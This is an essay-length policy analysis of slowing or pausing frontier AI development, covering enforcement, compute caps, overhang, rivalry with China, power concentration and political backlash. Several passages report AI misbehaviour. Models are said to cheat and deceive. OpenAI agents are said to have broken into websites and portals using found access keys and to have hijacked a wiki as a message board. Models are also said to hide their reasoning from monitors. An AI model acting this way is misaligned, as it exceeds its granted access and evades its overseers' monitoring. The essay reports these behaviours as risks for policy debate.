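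These pauses show that a company can stop for safety reasons and survive. They also fit the view that a company acting alone can sustain a pause for only weeks or months.

A government can act faster than a company would choose to. In June, Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to Reuters' *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, but it suggests that the main obstacle to the American government slowing its own companies is a lack of will rather than power.

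Another problem is that American competition law may forbid companies from pausing together. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used the act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

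### What altruists could change

Donors can't remove some of the obstacles to a slowdown. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI, so a slowdown would cost millions of investors money. Donors also can't end the rivalry between the United States and China or stop researchers from finding better algorithms.

They have a better chance of changing what leaders believe. A government that sees no danger will not want even a perfect agreement, so evidence of the danger may matter more than the details of a treaty. Demonstrations of what models do when they escape control, briefings for officials, and public campaigns all help persuade leaders. Carlsmith considers political will the most important bottleneck. The refusals in Washington and Beijing are among the easiest setbacks to reverse, because a new president or a serious accident could change them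 within weeks.

Money can also pay for ways to check an agreement. A million dollars would support a few engineers for a year or two to work on chip monitors or try to break other people's designs. It could also fund lawyers to draft an antitrust exemption, or meetings where American and Chinese scientists work out what each side would let the other inspect. Governments could then build on this work when they wanted a deal.

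The best choice among these depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. New monitoring devices would take years to design, test and install, so they will probably be of little use if AI automates its own research in 2027. A slowdown that soon would have to rely on cruder methods, such as counting chips and switching them off, which need far less new technology but a lot of political will. Donors who expect transformative AI soon should therefore put more into persuasion and diplomacy, while those who expect it in the 2030s have more reason to fund engineers to develop monitoring devices.

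## What extra time would buy, and how slowing could backfire

The case for delaying AI depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay. If safety work cuts the risk of launching AI by 10% a year, people alive today might be best off waiting most of a decade, but if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, they might be best off with no delay. Nobody has measured this rate, so people argue about it from indirect evidence.

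Amodei thinks extra time is worth far more now than it was in 2023. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can observe these problems and test remedies.

He is probably right about the direction of the change but may exaggerate its size. Researchers have learned a lot from weak systems. One of the main methods companies use to make chatbots follow instructions grew out of 2017 experiments in which people trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots by judging its attempts. A pause in 2023 might have produced similar advances.

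Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the research. They may disagree less than it seems. For example, if two years of work cut the risk from 40% to 20%, that would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would still be appalling.

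The value of extra time depends partly on whether researchers can work on alignment in parallel. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. If it does, hiring more people would help little, and a two-year delay would give time for between a fifteenth and a fifth of the work.

### Progress and setbacks in 2025 and 2026

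In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that several breakthroughs had convinced him researchers were on track to build something like an accurate MRI scanner for AI, which would reveal what happens inside a model. He added that AI as a whole was further ahead than this research and advancing very quickly.

Companies also neglect safety practices that already exist. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the current bottleneck is political will*, cites SaferAI ratings in which Anthropic came first with only 35%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every point would have scored 59%. Extra time could therefore reduce the risk without new discoveries, but only if somebody made companies use it to adopt these practices.

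The setbacks of 2026 were easier to see than the advances. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a private Medicare statistics portal in Australia (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

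These incidents do not prove that alignment methods are getting worse. Companies now run far more agents, and far more capable ones, so the damage could grow even if the rate of misbehaviour fell. A better measure would compare how often equally capable models misbehave from one year to the next. But safety methods have to keep up with the models companies build, and in 2026 they often did not.

### Whether AI can speed up safety research

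If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, less safety work will get done for each step in capability. For example, if AI doubled the pace of capabilities research and made safety research 1.5 times as fast, researchers would do 25% less safety work per step (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75).

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. A researcher who changes an algorithm can often see within hours whether a model's score has improved. It is much harder to tell whether a model has become honest or only better at seeming honest. An AI that cheats to get a high score could also cheat when people ask it for safety research.

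Other safety tasks are easy to check. If an AI finds a way to trick a model into helping a terrorist, people can try the trick themselves. AI could do much of this work, but the harder tasks would still limit progress. If AI made half of all safety research ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

A slowdown could close the gap by moving chips from capabilities to safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have the figures audited, and cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for other research, which includes safety, from 4% to 11%. Most of the remaining chips go to serving customers. If the speed of research grows with the square root of computing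 power, capabilities research would slow to about 54% of its former pace, while the other research would become about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would do three times as much safety work for each step in capability as before.

Carlsmith notes that automated safety research needs both capable models and chips to run them on. A halt that switched off most data centres would therefore prevent much of the research that could make the extra time useful.

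### Other uses for the time

Governments and companies could also use a delay to protect AI from theft. Parrack warns that China or another state could wipe out an American lead overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, and that AI companies are not on track to stop a determined government.

Legislators need time as well. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that lawmaking becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than developing a new model. But people can waste time too. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is fairly cheap, and the US government's own AI plan mentions it, but Congress still had not required it when *the current bottleneck is political will* appeared.

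A longer delay would allow more ambitious projects. One is whole brain emulation, or copying the working structure of a human brain into a computer. This could produce fast digital researchers to study alignment. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large effort might speed it up a lot. He still expects it to take longer than building capable AI researchers, because it depends on slow biological experiments.

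### Overhang

A pause can build up an overhang if the inputs to AI keep improving while training stops. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use for chips, spending and algorithms (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25-fold a year), effective compute would grow about 127-fold in two years.

Suppose governments stop all large training runs for two years and then let them resume. The table shows how far developers could jump, and how much later they would reach a given level of effective compute than if there had been no pause. (It leaves out the months that the first new training run would take.)

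| During the two-year pause | Jump when training resumes | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms all continue as before | 127-fold | None |
| Spending stops growing | 20-fold | 9 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve at half the usual rate | 7-fold | 15 months |
| Nobody adds chips and algorithms improve at half the usual rate | 3-fold | 19 months |

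In the top row, the pause does more harm than good. Equally powerful AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the pause, but nobody gets to study the models that would have come in between, and society has to absorb two years of change at once. In the bottom row, most of the delay remains. Governments that pause training should therefore also limit the supply of chips.

They can also make developers resume gradually. If each new model could use at most four times the effective compute of the one before, developers would need three models to make a 20-fold increase and four to make a 127-fold one. Researchers could study each model before the next arrived.

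Putting the chips to other uses does not remove the overhang. If Larsen and Dean's cap ended suddenly, the company in their example could move its chips from serving customers back to capabilities research and immediately have 3.4 times as many chips for that research.

Some people who worry about an overhang, including wolajacy, also worry that a pause would scare off investors and bring on an AI winter. These fears can't both be fully justified. If investors leave, companies will buy fewer chips and the jump in capabilities after the pause will be smaller, but there will be no winter if investors keep paying for chips.

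### Power for whoever enforces the limits

A slowdown requires someone to decide who may build what, and they could abuse that authority. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fears that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as many others were trying to catch up. Even well-meant rules can favor the leaders. A safety case that costs, say, $20 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Governments can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the largest training runs.

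Government power is a greater worry. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects American security agencies to take control of AI one crisis at a time. He describes an executive order under which the National Security Agency decides which models are a matter of national security, and officials get early access to new models and four weeks to respond. Once officials can delay a release, they may keep finding reasons to extend the delay.

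Leicht notes that modern states have usually managed to restrict powerful technologies, such as missiles and supercomputers, and he expects the same of AI, which depends on centralised infrastructure. A government that controlled the best AI and most of the chips could use them to watch for anyone building a rival. Leicht is describing security policy rather than a deliberate slowdown, but a government could misuse the controls that enforce a slowdown in the same way.

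Enforcement could also intrude on ordinary life. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and inspectors might have to look at what people are computing to tell those uses from forbidden training. Inspectors who control uranium, by contrast, do not need to know how people use the electricity it produces. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to police algorithms worldwide "extremely scary".

He worries most about international arrangements, because rival countries have no neutral regulator they would all trust. They might merge their work into a single project, or one country might use AI to gain military supremacy and impose limits on everyone else. Either would put enormous power in a few hands.

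Rapid development could do so too, by giving one company or government a decisive lead before courts and legislatures had time to respond. Leicht argues that a moderate slowdown might even prevent a crackdown, because politicians may close laboratories or take them over if AI advances so fast that they panic. To spread power out, he wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share oversight with the security agencies. Carlsmith also suggests several independent oversight bodies and requirements to publish what they do.

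### Ground lost to rivals

A slowdown does harm if it holds back only the countries or companies that would have used AI responsibly. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this danger, which includes permanent domination by an authoritarian state.

Parrack has the best reply for the United States. The country is only a few months ahead of China in research, but it has about nine times as much computing power for AI, an advantage that would take China years to match. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could cut its research computing by about 70% and still keep pace with the Chinese company.

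Larsen and Dean recommend a slightly lower cap of 15%. If the American company went from 64% to 15% and its Chinese rival changed nothing, the American company would have about 82% of its rival's computing for research and would work at about 90% of its rival's speed. It would lose a little over a month of its lead each year, so the United States could keep such a cap for a year or two but not for ten.

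Parrack's argument depends on the chip advantage lasting, so it could fail if export controls fail. Four Chinese companies could also pool their chips, which would give their joint project more computing power than any single American company has.

A slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, note that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This effect weakens as China approaches the lead, because it has less to copy.

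Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building data centres, which might send the construction abroad. Their bill tries to prevent that by banning exports of advanced AI chips to any country without similar laws, according to a clause quoted in a comment on *contra leicht on ai pauses*.

A company that pauses alone can limit what it loses to less careful competitors by making the pause conditional on others joining. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company stop its capabilities research and move those employees to alignment and products. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training. It would lose some time, but it would keep its staff and learn whether others were willing to join.

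### Political backlash

Carlsmith warns that a clumsy attempt at restraint could turn people against AI safety without making anyone safer. Opponents of restraint already have money, and The Argument describes how one of their funds, Leading the Future, copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that ran advertisements against politicians who opposed the industry. An unpopular pause would be easy for such a fund to campaign against.

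Restraint could also become a cause of one party or faction. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, thinks a moratorium on data centres would crash the AI market and calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics". He expects a pause to appeal to the radical wings of both parties but not to centrists, according to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, which disputes much of his argument.

Campaigners may also stir up anger that they cannot direct. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack on an AI chief executive that some of the public celebrated and people in AI safety condemned. It suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because experts raised the alarm before building a broad political movement that could give people better ways to act.

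Grace thinks people exaggerate the danger of involving the public. The evidence from 2026 partly supports her, since political funds on the safety side gained ground on Leading the Future. But Congress had not passed any law that would impose large costs on voters, so the backlash against a real slowdown could be much stronger.

Doing nothing could cause a backlash as well. After a serious accident, politicians would probably act in a hurry. Leicht's example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks and which greatly expanded the government's powers. Passing a modest law with clear limits before an accident might prevent a much worse law afterwards.

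### Danger from AI that already exists

A pause in training does not stop people from using the models they already have. Leicht expects today's most dangerous abilities to reach models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Companies can build safeguards into such models, but users can train the safeguards away.

If only the leading AI developers pause, others could catch up, and banks and hospitals would then lose the head start they can get from early access to the leaders' new models. A pause by all developers would give banks and hospitals time to fix their systems without having to prepare for a stronger model.

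Carlsmith points out that rising biological danger is a reason to pause earlier, if people are going to pause at all, because the models in circulation would then be less capable. Governments can reduce the danger during a pause by screening DNA orders, funding vaccines and restricting the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. These measures would protect people from existing AI whether or not superintelligence is close.

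### Pauses that do not end

Bans on research have often been temporary. In 1974, biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference the next year, they matched safety precautions to the danger of each kind of experiment, and most of the work resumed. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the moratorium three years later, after creating a new review process.

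Other restrictions last for decades. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it applied even to aircraft that nobody below could hear. It had no expiry date, and President Trump did not order regulators to repeal it until 2025.

A limit on computing power could become outdated in the same way, because it restricts an ingredient of dangerous AI rather than the danger itself. If researchers found a safe way to train large models, the limit would still prohibit training them. Officials might also be reluctant to lift it, since they would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for cures that arrived sooner.

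Grace considers overregulating AI a tiny danger compared with regulating it too little. That is convincing to anyone who gives future generations a lot of weight, but less so to a 70-year-old who would die during an unnecessary decade of waiting. Carlsmith doubts that people could hold back superintelligence forever even if they wanted to, because any real system for restraining it will be too imperfect. A ban that slowly fails is also dangerous, since whoever evaded it first might be less careful than the developers who obeyed it.

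Legislators can guard against a permanent pause with a sunset clause, under which the restriction expires unless they vote to renew it. Supporters of a longer pause then have to prove their case. But the pause could also lapse because the legislature is deadlocked, even if no one has shown that AI is safe.

### Early or late, slower or stopped

Most of these harms depend on when people slow AI development and by how much. The table gives rough judgements for a full stop soon, a full stop when AI is close to superintelligence, and a slower pace throughout.

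| Harm | Early stop | Late stop | Lower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Large, because the stop has to last longer | Smaller if the stop is short | Smallest, because developers keep using new chips |
| Concentrated power | Enforcers have weaker AI | Enforcers may control AI that nobody can resist | Depends on who does the constant monitoring |
| Lost ground | Rivals have longer to catch up | Rivals have less time, but losing the lead costs more | Small while the leader can match its rivals' speed |
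| Backlash | Strong if voters have seen little harm | Weaker if the danger is obvious | Weakest |
| Existing AI | Least capable | Most capable | Becomes more capable each year |
| Permanence | Most likely | Less likely | Least likely, because nobody has to restart anything |

One large advantage of a later stop is that researchers would have better AI to study and to help them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes safety researchers twice as productive today and will make them five times as productive in a year. A one-year stop would be worth two years of unaided research if it began now and five if it began in a year. Waiting would then be better unless the later stop had more than a 60% chance of not happening, because at 60% its expected value would also be two years (0.4 × 5 = 2).

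That chance could be high, because governments are slow. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than the driver expects. If AI doubled in capability every two months and governments took six months to impose a halt, they would face systems eight times as capable as the ones that had alarmed them. The calculation also assumes that people could safely use the stronger AI during the stop, which the escapes of 2026 make doubtful.

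Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This plan limits how much China could catch up, but it gives up much of what researchers could learn from a later pause.

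A lower pace avoids many of these harms but may buy very little time. Lifland estimates how far several measures would push back the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before each new model can help build the next | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

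Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. These are median estimates from very uncertain models, but they suggest that the companies' promises so far would give safety researchers hardly any extra time.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more lasting policy. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favor combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period has more effect later. Leicht warns that companies could get around limits on resources fairly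 easily by, for instance, labeling capabilities research as product development, so auditors would need to see the work itself.

Some of the remedies also conflict. Limits on chips reduce the overhang, but enforcing them requires giving inspectors more power. Export controls protect a lead, but they may make China less willing to join an agreement. A sunset clause prevents an endless pause, but if every limit expired on the same day, developers could use the whole overhang at once. A law could avoid this by ending the training ban after two years and keeping a limit on how much each new model could exceed the previous one for a few more years.
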